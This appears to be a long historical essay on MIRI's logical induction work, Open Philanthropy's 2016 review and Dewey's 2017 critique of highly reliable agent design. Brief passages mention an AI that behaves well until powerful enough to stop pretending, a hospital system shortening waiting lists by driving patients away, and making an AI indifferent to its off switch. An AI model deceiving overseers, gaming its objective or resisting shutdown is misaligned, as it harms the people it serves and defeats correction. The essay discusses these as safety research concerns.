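The fourth step depends on the firm's orders varying continuously with prices. If each price moves up when the firm wants to buy and down when it wants to sell, but stays between $0 and $1, L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one set of prices will not move. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The program searches for a close approximation to these prices, at which the firm gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on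 day *n*. Its gains over all time then total less than $1.

If some trader could exploit the market, one of its accounts would make unlimited gains. The firm holds a fixed fraction of that account and can lose at most $2 on everything else, so it would make unlimited gains too. But the firm gains less than $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

### What logical inductors can do

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 features that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm for only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit in practice. Ten more followed as theorems. This is the best evidence that the criterion captures something about good reasoning, because a definition tailored to one or two features would be unlikely to yield so many others.

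The price of each sentence converges to a limit, and these limits obey the laws of probability. The limit is 1 for provable sentences, 0 for refutable ones, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

Well before that, logical inductors learn patterns faster than the deductive process can confirm them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. On day *n*, the reasoner assigns a probability to the claim that the program will output one of these numbers when given *n*. That probability approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if running the program on *n* would take vastly more than *n* days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures that he learned to trust the latest ones before he could prove them. The separate probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 also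 come to add up to 1, so a single method now achieves the results of both papers from April.

Logical inductors also come to trust themselves in a way that the proof-based agents could not. Roughly, given that it will later be more than 95 per cent confident of a claim, a logical inductor now assigns that claim a probability of at least about 95 per cent. It makes exceptions for paradoxical sentences about its own future probabilities. It learns to expect that a search for a contradiction in its axioms will not find one in any reasonable time, but it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent. This is close to the self-trust that Soares had seen in people and wanted to turn into mathematics, but it covers only beliefs, and a parent that builds a successor also has to trust the successor's choices.

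### What the theorems leave out

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, calls logical induction a partial solution. Nearly all of its guarantees concern what happens eventually. One theorem shows, for example, that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its probabilities are set to zero on day 23, because the criterion allows terrible probabilities on any finite number of days.

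There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any level below 1, and give a day after which the sentence's probability would stay above that level. One could then test whether an arbitrary sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its probability is below any of these levels after the day given. A sentence with no proof would eventually fail this check, because its probability settles at a value below 1. The test would always give the right answer, but logicians have known since the 1930s that no such test exists.

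The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it simulates a growing number of traders and finds prices by trying one set after another. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it for practical use. They compared it to Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable but has inspired practical methods that combine many predictors. They suggested building a small version for a narrow subject, with simple traders and approximate prices, but left open whether that would work.

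For the problem of decisions, the most important limitation is that a logical inductor does not act. It cannot select which questions to work on, so nobody can direct its computation to one conjecture. It also does not supply the missing theory of logical counterfactuals. In 1993, before anyone had proved Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could sensibly say that if it were false, a certain unusual kind of elliptic curve would exist. Once the theorem was proved, its falsehood would, in strict logic, imply every statement, including 1 = 2. A logical inductor probably gives reasonable answers to such questions while the matter is still open, but Garrabrant and colleagues had not proved that it does. An agent facing its copy needs this kind of answer about the action it will not take.

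### The objection about eventual good behaviour

One of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers made a more basic criticism while reviewing *Inductive Coherence*. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably now, and argued that a guarantee of eventually excellent reasoning mainly describes how powerful a system is. With limited computing power, a system could meet the guarantee and still be dangerous, because the guarantee allows it to be certain of something it has not proved, as long as more computing would correct the error. The adviser also argued that a system could miss some patterns and be perfectly safe if it were appropriately uncertain.

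As an example of more promising work, the adviser cited Q-learning, a popular method in which an AI system estimates how much reward each action will bring. The method assumes that the system will take whichever action has the highest estimate. If ten actions are all worth nothing and the estimates contain random errors, the highest estimate will probably be above zero, so the system is consistently too optimistic. A later version, double Q-learning, reduces this bias by using one set of estimates to pick the action and another to judge it. Researchers then applied it to modern systems, which performed better as a result.

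Soares agreed that this was good research, but he expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI's help. He described MIRI's own work as using simple mathematical models to fill "the most basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning". He traced the rest of the disagreement to whether basic research could change how people build AI and whether safety required it, the same questions that had divided him and the advisers over the Löbian obstacle.

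This reply explains why MIRI chose the work but doesn't answer the objection. The adviser was writing about the earlier paper, but the criticism also applies to logical induction, as the ruined 23rd day shows. The theorems don't establish that a logical inductor's beliefs are sound on any particular day. The work therefore has to be justified by what people can learn from the ideal. For example, knowing that continuous trading makes paradoxes manageable might help someone design a practical system that reasons about itself.

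### Later work

Other researchers still treat logical induction as the standard for judging new ideas. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature". A simple betting market on mathematics pays out when somebody proves a sentence, so its prices measure how likely the sentence is to be proved, which may be quite different from how likely it is to be true. Logical induction avoids this problem by valuing shares in all the worlds that remain possible, so the prices of a sentence and its negation come to add up to $1 even if nobody can prove either.

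*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) takes a different approach to similar questions. A heuristic estimator would estimate a mathematical quantity from arguments that fall short of proof. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed its basic principle in 2022, which is to presume that two things are independent until someone gives an argument that they are connected. If each of two conditions holds for a tenth of all numbers, one presumes that both hold for a hundredth. If an argument then shows that the first condition implies the second, the estimate rises to a tenth. The heuristic estimator is meant to reach this figure from that argument, whereas a logical inductor might reach it without any argument about this question, by giving more weight to methods that had done well on similar ones.

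## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of the research

By 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering whether to fund a large expansion of MIRI, but it found MIRI's research unusually hard to judge. MIRI worked outside universities, on problems that often fitted no academic field, so few people were clearly qualified to assess it. Open Philanthropy therefore asked MIRI for a sample of its best recent results, collected opinions on them from two groups of readers, and had MIRI predict those opinions in advance.

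### The sample and the reviewers

MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months, all in highly reliable agent design. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on building a limited form of self-trust in HOL, a piece of proof-checking software. The other four were about logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy called *Optimal Predictors*, and the then unpublished work on logical induction.

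The selection leaned towards newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute and to avoid older work on which Paul Christiano, one of its own advisers, might have collaborated. These were sensible reasons, but they made the sample a weaker guide to MIRI's best work. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, wrote that he had thought of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result. The fifth item on his own list was a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, which is to find a set of strategies rich enough for players to learn to predict one another while all of them are learning. He gave that paper at least a 40 per cent chance of a good outside review, a higher chance than he gave any paper the reviewers read.

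Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two outside reviewers read each paper on logical uncertainty, but only one read the HOL paper, because hardly anyone had the right background. (That adds up to seven outside reviews, although the funder counted eight outside reviewers.)

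The outside reviewers did not see logical induction, the result that MIRI considered its most impressive, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, saw a presentation and wrote their own reviews. MIRI's *Revisions* dates the first abridged draft to August 6, 2016 and the full paper to September 12, after the funder had made its decision.

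Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the outside reviewers whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited time. He did not ask them about AI risk. The advisers had to judge how far each paper advanced MIRI's agenda and how much the danger from AI would fall with more work of the same kind. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, including many conversations at MIRI. Beckstead, Dewey, Holden Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

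### What MIRI predicted

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked Soares and Yudkowsky what the reviewers would say and which of their opinions should count. Soares replied with rough probabilities and warned that he had not thought about them very hard. The table shows his forecasts for three papers alongside the outside reviews that Open Philanthropy later published.

| Paper | Forecast: bad | Forecast: "meh" | Forecast: good | Outside reviews |
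|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | One, very favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two, both unimpressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two, both strongly critical |

Soares put the chance of a bad verdict on *Optimal Predictors* at 40 per cent, a "meh" one at 35 and a good one at 25. The paper's reviews are not public, but Open Philanthropy called them very mixed. Soares expected the advisers to be harsher on the papers' relevance to AI risk than the outsiders were on the mathematics. He put the chance of a bad verdict on relevance at 45 per cent for *Inductive Coherence* and 55 per cent for the HOL paper.

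Yudkowsky predicted more generally that the most useful ideas would not look impressive. He expected any technique that people could eventually use in a safe AI to have a "very simple" core, perhaps three paragraphs long. He thought a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would assume that anyone could have come up with it. He wrote that where MIRI's solutions looked hard, its researchers were "flailing around" in a subject that still confused them.

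Yudkowsky's example was an early proposal by Stuart Armstrong for making an AI indifferent to whether someone presses its off switch. The proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress because people had previously only joked that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the switch, and afterwards they could see a definite unsolved problem. On this view, the main benefit of current research came from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were unsolved.

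If Yudkowsky was right, the difficulty of a proof is a poor guide to its value. But many ideas are simple because they contain little, and a reviewer who thinks "I could have done that" will often be correct. His account explains why a good result might get a poor review, but it gives an outsider no way to identify good results.

### The reviews

The outside reviewer of the HOL paper called it "an important milestone" towards analysing systems that have some understanding of themselves. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Both advisers who read the paper also thought well of the work but doubted that real AI systems would need it.

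Neither outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* found a mistake, but both questioned its purpose. One did not see why the properties it guarantees were the right ones to want. The same reviewer suspected that there was no general procedure for telling how close one of the method's early probabilities was to its final value, which would make those probabilities hard to use in a decision. Logical induction turned out to have a very similar limitation. The other reviewer wanted natural examples in which the method did better than earlier ones, and Soares agreed that the lack of such examples was a weakness.

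*Asymptotic Convergence* fared worst. One outside reviewer said a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus more time to write a correct proof, and found several problems in MIRI's proof.

The paper describes a way of choosing among forecasters by comparing their scores. Its proof has to show that bad luck will not make the best possible forecaster look much worse than a rival. The proof used a limit on the chance that the rival's lead exceeds some number. That limit is valid only if the number is fixed in advance, but the proof used a number that depended on how many comparisons had taken place, which is random. Similarly, a guess has a one-in-six chance of matching the roll of a die only if it is made before the throw.

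The reviewer suggested fixing the proof by applying the limit separately to every possible number of comparisons. The chance that the rival gets too far ahead at any point is at most the sum of the chances for each number. The revised proof uses this approach, and the sum stays small because each extra comparison shrinks the chance by a constant factor. For instance, if the first chance were one in 1,000 and each later one were half the one before, the total could not exceed one in 500. The reviewer had also questioned whether certain quantities in the proof depended only on earlier observations. Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's three authors, wrote a note confirming that they did, and MIRI added the clarifications to the paper.

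Before the review, Soares said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. He later admitted that the proof had been "a bit lax". The theorem survived, so he was right about the result, but a reader could not have relied on the proof as MIRI first published it.

The same reviewer also asked why MIRI had not simply used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with good records. The reviewer seems to have missed the paper's answer to this. Soares pointed out that the paper's example, in which each coin toss settles many predictions at once, is designed to defeat such methods. The paper explains the difficulty without naming the standard method, so the writing is probably partly to blame.

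A more basic complaint was that MIRI had assumed unlimited computing power to study a problem that exists only because computing power is limited, which the reviewer called "rather intriguing if not self-defeating". Soares answered that the existing ideals of prediction could not be computed at all and still did not cover mathematical conjectures, so a method that a computer could run in principle, however slowly, was a step forward. That is a fair defence of starting there, but it does not show whether the later steps will ever reach a usable method.

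Four of the advisers' reviews of relevance to AI safety are public. Two more are missing because one adviser did not give permission. One adviser rated the HOL work as about as promising as other safety research, and another rated it less promising than usual. The two public ratings of the other papers fall between "less promising than usual" and "no special claim to relevance". The adviser who read *Inductive Coherence* thought that studying a real system such as AlphaGo would easily give stronger results. For example, if AlphaGo is sure of winning from a position it can reach in one move, it ought to be equally sure now, and researchers could examine how this consistency improves with further search or longer training.

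The adviser who read *Asymptotic Convergence* was more sympathetic to the general aim and thought that better theoretical understanding probably makes systems safer. But MIRI seemed to the adviser to be trying very hard to give a system the right set of hypotheses from the start. The adviser preferred to assume that people would get something wrong and to build systems that could withstand the mistake.

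Soares's forecasts held up moderately well. His figures imply an expected total of about 0.7 good reviews among the five public outside reviews, and one was good. However, that review was of the HOL paper, which he had given only a 10 per cent chance of a good reception. The HOL paper is also the most technically elaborate of the three. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore fits the reviews fairly well, since the reviewers admired complicated work and were unimpressed by simple work, though the simple work may have deserved that response.

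### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It called the second judgment particularly tentative, and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if MIRI pursued them well. The advisers agreed much more firmly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) within 20 years.

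Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, so the scenario the advisers had in mind now looks much more likely. They may still have been wrong about what would help in that scenario.

In the review's most quoted finding, Open Philanthropy judged the reviewed work, taken together, to be about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It made an exception for the technical quality of the HOL paper and added that a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

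Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics, called the comparison "bemusingly unfair". Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, found it plausible only if the student was among the most talented at Oxford. He thought much of the value lay in framing the problems, which can sometimes make the solutions easy, and suspected that the reviewers had paid more attention to the solutions. He also thought it much easier to make quick progress on details in an established field than to lay the foundations of a new one. Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy but played no part in the grant decision, had a similar reaction to the write-up and also donated to MIRI that year.

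Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, but it gave $500,000 for one year. It had several reasons for making a grant at all. It was unsure of its own assessment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It wanted more people working on AI risk and a wider range of approaches. It credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. It hoped that MIRI's new research on machine learning would be better. It also thought MIRI deserved some compensation for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

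Besides its reservations about the research, the funder believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and it worried that only one of MIRI's staff had much experience with machine learning. It thought someone could argue for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled its attitude. The sum was close to what it expected to give fairly strong academic researchers. The size of the grant is very weak evidence of how the funder rated the papers, because it warned that MIRI's research alone was not necessarily worth that much.

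Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year, and in 2017 it made a much larger one. To renew support after two years, it expected to need a stronger and more easily checked case that the research was relevant, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit.

### Judging work that outsiders find hard to follow

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as mostly reasonable. But it remained more confident than the reviewers that the two papers on logical uncertainty were important steps, because they had led directly to logical induction. It suggested that the reviewers may have missed this either because MIRI had explained itself badly or because the importance of the results was hard to judge from the papers alone.

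The outside reviewers were well placed to judge whether a proof was sound and how hard it had been to find. But the relevance of the research depends on how people will build powerful AI, and the advisers expected them to use methods much like those of 2016. MIRI also assumed that aligning a smarter-than-human system will be extremely hard without a principled theory of how it reasons, which no review of papers could test. Even a dull paper on the theory may be an early step in necessary work if that assumption is true, but a brilliant one may be useless for safety if it is false.

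MIRI noted that all four advisers had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out safety research closer to ordinary machine learning, so they had already chosen a different approach. This does not make them wrong, and a funder could hardly have found better-informed critics. Open Philanthropy also described no comparison group. The verdict would be easier to interpret if the same outsiders had read papers from another safety team without knowing who wrote them.

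MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. The reviews Open Philanthropy published give this some support. The adviser who read *Inductive Coherence* thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result. The one who read *Asymptotic Convergence* had to guess why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty. One guess concerned AI systems that modify themselves, and Soares replied that this was not high on his list of concerns.

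But if MIRI was right about this, the review was only weak evidence about its progress. Suppose that reviewers would be unimpressed 90 per cent of the time if MIRI had made no progress, and 80 per cent of the time if it had made a lot. A reader who began with even odds should then lower the chance of real progress only to about 47 per cent after a poor review. The warning gives a reason to discount bad reviews, but it also means that a funder cannot rely on reviews to tell a group that is making progress from one that is not. The barrier was not absolute, since someone with no ties to MIRI understood and admired the HOL paper, probably because it belonged to a field with established standards.

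Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, defended the research in the comments on Cotton-Barratt's post. She drew on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that young fields go through a period in which researchers cannot yet agree on what counts as good work. Salamon thought all of AI safety was in this period. She thought even a good private intuition could take years of technical research to turn into something whose value everyone in the field recognises. She worried that if researchers had to keep satisfying funders, they would choose problems that were easy to explain over problems that mattered.

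Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of this, but suspected that MIRI put too little effort into explaining the foundations of its work. In his experience, trying to explain an idea clearly often shows researchers that they don't understand it as well as they thought. He wanted MIRI to separate its reasons for choosing a mathematical model from the mathematics itself, and to write down when the real reason was a "slightly incoherent intuition", so that other people could see which parts needed work.

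He also had some direct evidence about MIRI's intuitions. He had once believed that decision theory hardly mattered for AI safety, and MIRI's researchers tried repeatedly to change his mind before succeeding more than a year later. He took this as a sign that they sometimes understood something important before they could explain it. But each failed explanation also made him less confident in the idea, because true ideas tend to be easier to explain. Soares, too, expected the work to become easier for outsiders to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving its chosen problems or failing to. That record would have to include the failures, because outsiders who hear only about the correct intuitions cannot tell how often MIRI's intuitions are correct.

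## Whether a finished theory would help with real AI systems

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review found that MIRI had made limited progress, but that does not settle how useful a finished theory would be. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave the fullest published statement of doubt in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey 2017). He wrote it as a snapshot of his own beliefs. Colleagues, advisers and MIRI's staff had already disagreed with parts of a draft, and he thought it very likely that some of it would turn out to be mistaken, though he did not know which parts.

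### Which of MIRI's premises Dewey accepted

MIRI's leaders believed that without significant progress on highly reliable agent design (HRAD), an advanced AI system would very probably cause catastrophic harm. Dewey often had trouble getting a crisp reason out of his conversations with them, so he restated their argument in wording he shared with Holden Karnofsky:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems nobody will be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
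2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make lots of mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.

If all three are true, designers without such a description will probably cause a catastrophe, so they should work out the description first. The argument does not depend on an AI going wrong in any particular way. Dewey compared it to the case for basic science, in which dissatisfaction with existing explanations led people such as Maxwell, Einstein and Turing to important truths that nobody could have predicted.

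He agreed that certain systems would have a point of no return. He also agreed, for most or all of MIRI's reasons, that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory are unsatisfying as descriptions of good reasoning. He accepted only that some plausible kinds of design error would be catastrophic, which is a much weaker claim than that minor errors probably would be. Suppose a design involves 50 decisions and the designers have a 5 per cent chance of getting each one wrong. If every mistake is catastrophic, they have about an 8 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If only one mistake in twenty is catastrophic, they have about an 88 per cent chance.

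Nate Soares, replying under the write-up, proposed a version of the premise between these two. He wrote that designers can make many early mistakes that seem small but leave the resulting system extremely difficult to align. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program that copies a name into a space for 16 characters without checking the name's length will keep going until it meets a zero. If an attacker sends 500 characters, the program writes most of them over whatever lies next in memory, which can let the attacker take control of the computer. Programmers sometimes forget the check, and the decision is still a major source of security holes.

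This is a good example of a small choice that became hard to reverse once a lot of software depended on it. But people have lived with C for half a century because they can patch a program after someone breaks into it. The comparison supports a prediction of catastrophe only if nobody can patch the AI. Soares himself did not expect a safe AI's code to be bug-free or proved safe, and he thought most serious flaws would simply stop the system from working.

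Dewey also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they have some description of what it is doing that makes them confident it is aligned, so he was asking for nearly as much assurance as MIRI was. In the comments, he wrote that every approach he knew of, including HRAD, would fall well short of the certainty of a proof. He hoped for a basic explanation of why a certain design should be aligned, along with enough theory and testing to show that the real system followed the explanation. This is close to MIRI's own idea of formal understanding, but Dewey doubted that HRAD would ever provide it.

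### What Dewey's probabilities imply

Dewey thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI systems. He estimated a 20 per cent or so chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for other research, and considered the lower figure the one that mattered for decisions.

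The fall from 20 to 10 per cent means that Dewey expected other research to make the theory unnecessary in half of the cases where it would have helped on its own. His preferred alternative was to train AI systems to reason as people do, and he was about 75 per cent confident that such work was more promising than HRAD. If there had been a 75 per cent chance that this alternative would make HRAD unnecessary, whether or not HRAD worked, the 20 per cent would have fallen to 5. He may have stopped at 10 because one approach can be more promising than another without being sufficient, or because a theory might be most useful in the cases where learning from people fails.

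MIRI thought other research was very unlikely to make up for a lack of progress on HRAD. Someone who accepted Dewey's 20 per cent, but gave other research only a one-in-ten chance of making the theory unnecessary, would arrive at 18 per cent instead of 10, a fairly small difference. The two views differ much more about what happens if the theory fails, since Dewey would still have had a promising alternative and MIRI would have had almost nothing. Dewey suspected that this was the main disagreement, and was not sure that he and MIRI differed much about whether HRAD would apply to early systems.

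### Why a theory of ideal reasoning might not apply

HRAD aimed to produce sets of axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning. Dewey could not find any case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction are very close to what MIRI was looking for, and they did not seem applicable to real systems either. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than MIRI promised.

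The lack of precedent might only mean that few people had tried. Dewey said that attempts to apply such descriptions were most likely to raise his estimate, and the comments under his write-up include a proposal for one. AlphaGo has to estimate the result of a calculation that is too long to carry out, which is a kind of logical uncertainty, so perhaps the theory could help explain how AlphaGo might fail. This would have been a fair test that didn't require waiting for advanced AI.

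Soares replied that AIXI had had limited influence partly because it combined ideas that the field already used, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. He thought Claude Shannon's theory of information, Alan Turing's theory of computation and Bayes's rule for revising probabilities were better examples of useful theory. Bayesian arguments still help people understand machine learning methods, and he expected a good account of logical uncertainty to help similarly. Engineers often stop a neural network from fitting random noise by penalising large values in its internal settings. In Bayesian terms, the penalty amounts to assuming beforehand that the right values are probably small, which explains why the method works and when it might not. But engineers can use the penalty without knowing this. Soares's examples show that theory is helpful, but MIRI's case depended on a theory that designers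 could hardly do without.

A correct theory might also require too much computation to use. The logical induction algorithm simulates an ever-growing number of traders, so a practical system would have to use an approximation, which might lose the properties that made the original attractive. For example, if a market simulated only a hundred traders, those hundred could not exploit it, but the theorem would not rule out exploitation by other traders. Dewey considered this problem plausible but had not gathered any evidence about it.

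His last worry was that the theory's concepts might not match how a real system works. A neural network that learns to predict its next input could perhaps, in principle, be described as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that description may be useless for finding out how the network works or might fail. Similarly, describing a taxi driver as an approximation of a perfect route-finder doesn't help anyone predict which turnings the driver will miss.

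Kaj Sotala suggested a more modest use for HRAD, by analogy with programs that run several processes on the same data. These processes can easily end up waiting for each other forever, so engineers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, to write requirements such as "any process that asks for the file will eventually get it". They can check a design against this requirement without describing the rest of the program, such as its speed and use of memory. Researchers might likewise use HRAD to describe what people want from one part of an AI. This answers the complaint that a complete description is unrealistic, but not the worry about mismatched concepts, because nobody in 2017 could identify the beliefs or decisions inside a large neural network the way an engineer can identify the processes and the file.

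### How much the lack of supporters counts

Dewey would have expected HRAD to win over more AI researchers if it were very promising. He gave the most weight to the funder's technical advisers, whom he considered some of the best-qualified outsiders to judge the work. He accepted that MIRI's position outside universities and its unusual way of writing would put some people off. But the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and some had admired the work on self-trust in proof-checking software. Researchers had also taken up other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to give an AI good values and how to build one that lets people correct it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the problem of values a central theme of his work. If MIRI's reputation had put researchers off HRAD, it would probably have put them off these topics too.

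Dewey then gave a counterexample from philosophy. He was pretty sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward, mostly because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated it had told him so. Yet it had gained far fewer supporters among professional philosophers than he would have expected. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication.

The same could have been true of HRAD, and he considered this the best argument against relying on AI researchers' opinions. He rejected it because he knew of no comparable group of AI experts who had studied HRAD closely and been impressed. One commenter added that most AI researchers had never heard of MIRI's problems, so their silence was not very informative. That is a good reason to ignore the silence of the field as a whole, but not the opinions of the advisers, who had read the papers.

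### Learning to reason from humans

In ordinary machine learning, a system develops its own way of making decisions as it learns to do well at a task. Suppose a hospital trains a system to shorten its waiting lists. The system may find that the lists get shorter when patients give up and stay at home, and nothing in the training discourages this. Dewey preferred to train systems directly on the reasoning, so that each step matched what people had demonstrated or would approve of. The system could then drive patients away only if a series of steps that people endorsed led to that decision. He based this proposal largely on the work of Paul Christiano, one of the funder's advisers.

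Dewey thought such a system could pick up people's rules of thumb and sanity checks along with their logic. A formal theory would have to include everything important from the start, but a system that learned from people might cope with problems its designers had not foreseen. He also wanted AI systems to notice when they were in an unfamiliar situation or about to do something that could cause serious harm, and then to act cautiously and consult people more. He did not think any of this was vastly harder than the tasks AI systems were already learning.

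Christiano argued that the proposal could work without an AI that understood human wishes perfectly, since even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed. He pictured the right behaviour as a point "surrounded by a massive crater of 'good enough' behaviors". An AI with good enough behaviour would have some mistaken ideas about what people want, but it would ask them and not manipulate them, so they could correct it. For instance, the hospital's system might be wrong about how much patients mind a longer journey and still ask before it closed a clinic. Over time, he thought, all the good enough starting points would lead to the same behaviour.

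If Christiano was right, most small errors are harmless and the third premise of MIRI's argument is false. But his argument is mainly about what an AI knows, and an AI can know what people would approve of without acting on it. One commenter on Dewey's write-up replied that AI systems would almost certainly be able to model human preferences, and that the hard parts would be motivating them to act on those preferences and making the learning reliable.

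Readers also wondered how an AI that learned from people could become much more intelligent than people. Christiano answered that a person can spend an hour on a task and then train an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI can spend an hour on a harder task and train its successor to do it in milliseconds, and so on. He hoped each AI would still reason in ways people would endorse if they knew more and thought faster. One critic suspected that small errors would build up from one AI to the next.

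Dewey gave three reasons for not being more than 75 per cent confident. Learned rules of reasoning might be much harder than formal ones to keep safe in very powerful systems, parts of HRAD might turn out to be necessary after all, and people had done little work on the whole approach. He also expected that if a lack of theory was dangerous, some of the resulting failures would probably show up in earlier, weaker systems, where researchers could learn from them. But he was fairly sure that some kinds of failure would not appear early, in particular an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending.

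### Whether the alternative had faced enough criticism

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, considered Christiano's approach one of the most promising available. But in his comments on the write-up, he worried that it looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Several people had looked into it without publishing their objections. Each might have found one problem and decided it was tolerable, without knowing how many the others had found.

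Dai raised one of these problems himself. If people disapprove of a powerful but dangerous technique, an AI that needs their approval cannot use it, but a rival AI with less careful owners can. Any plan for safe AI has to deal with this rivalry, and Dai thought that doing so would complicate the justification for Christiano's approach.

Christiano replied that he had made his proposals concrete, sometimes to the point of writing code, which made them easier to attack. He also thought MIRI would eventually meet many of the same problems. Logical inductors can be unreliable in much the same ways as trained networks, so an ideal agent built around one would need similar repairs. He took this as a reason to work on the difficulties the two approaches shared. Dewey added that MIRI's problems had received more work, but that the arguments for their importance were not much more mature than Christiano's.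 He had found Christiano's easier to understand, even though only one person was making them.

Dai's criticism was fair in 2017. It should have made Dewey less sure of his 75 per cent figure, but it did not make HRAD any more likely to apply to real systems.

### The grants of 2017 to 2020

Dewey was excited to support at least some HRAD work, because other funders were likely to neglect it and MIRI could use more money immediately. But he thought most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants came from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its dangers, and HRAD attracted few such people. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether its theory was more important than it looked, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth. One reader drew a different conclusion from the same figure, arguing that the right number of researchers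 for a topic with a 10 per cent chance of being decisive for human survival is "as many as are available".

Three months later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as in 2016. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives the main reason as a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field, which at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers thought was deserved. The review supplied part of the evidence Dewey had found missing in July, because it came from an AI expert who had studied the work and admired it. But Open Philanthropy had previously failed to find anyone similarly qualified who was comparably excited, so a single enthusiast is modest evidence, and it said it would not generally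 make such a grant on this basis alone. It was still sceptical because of what most of its advisers thought. By then it had also made several other grants in AI safety, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

| Awarded | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years |
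| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years |

These four grants for general support total about $14.6 million. The later increases do not mean that Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about the research. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. It gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant.

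MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the funder usually preferred not to provide more than half of an organisation's money. MIRI (2020) expected the fourth grant, plus the rest of the third, to cover about 60 per cent of its budget for two years. But $1.46 million of that money came from Ben Delo, a founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, and without it the share is about half. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* records the foundation's own contribution as $6,243,750.

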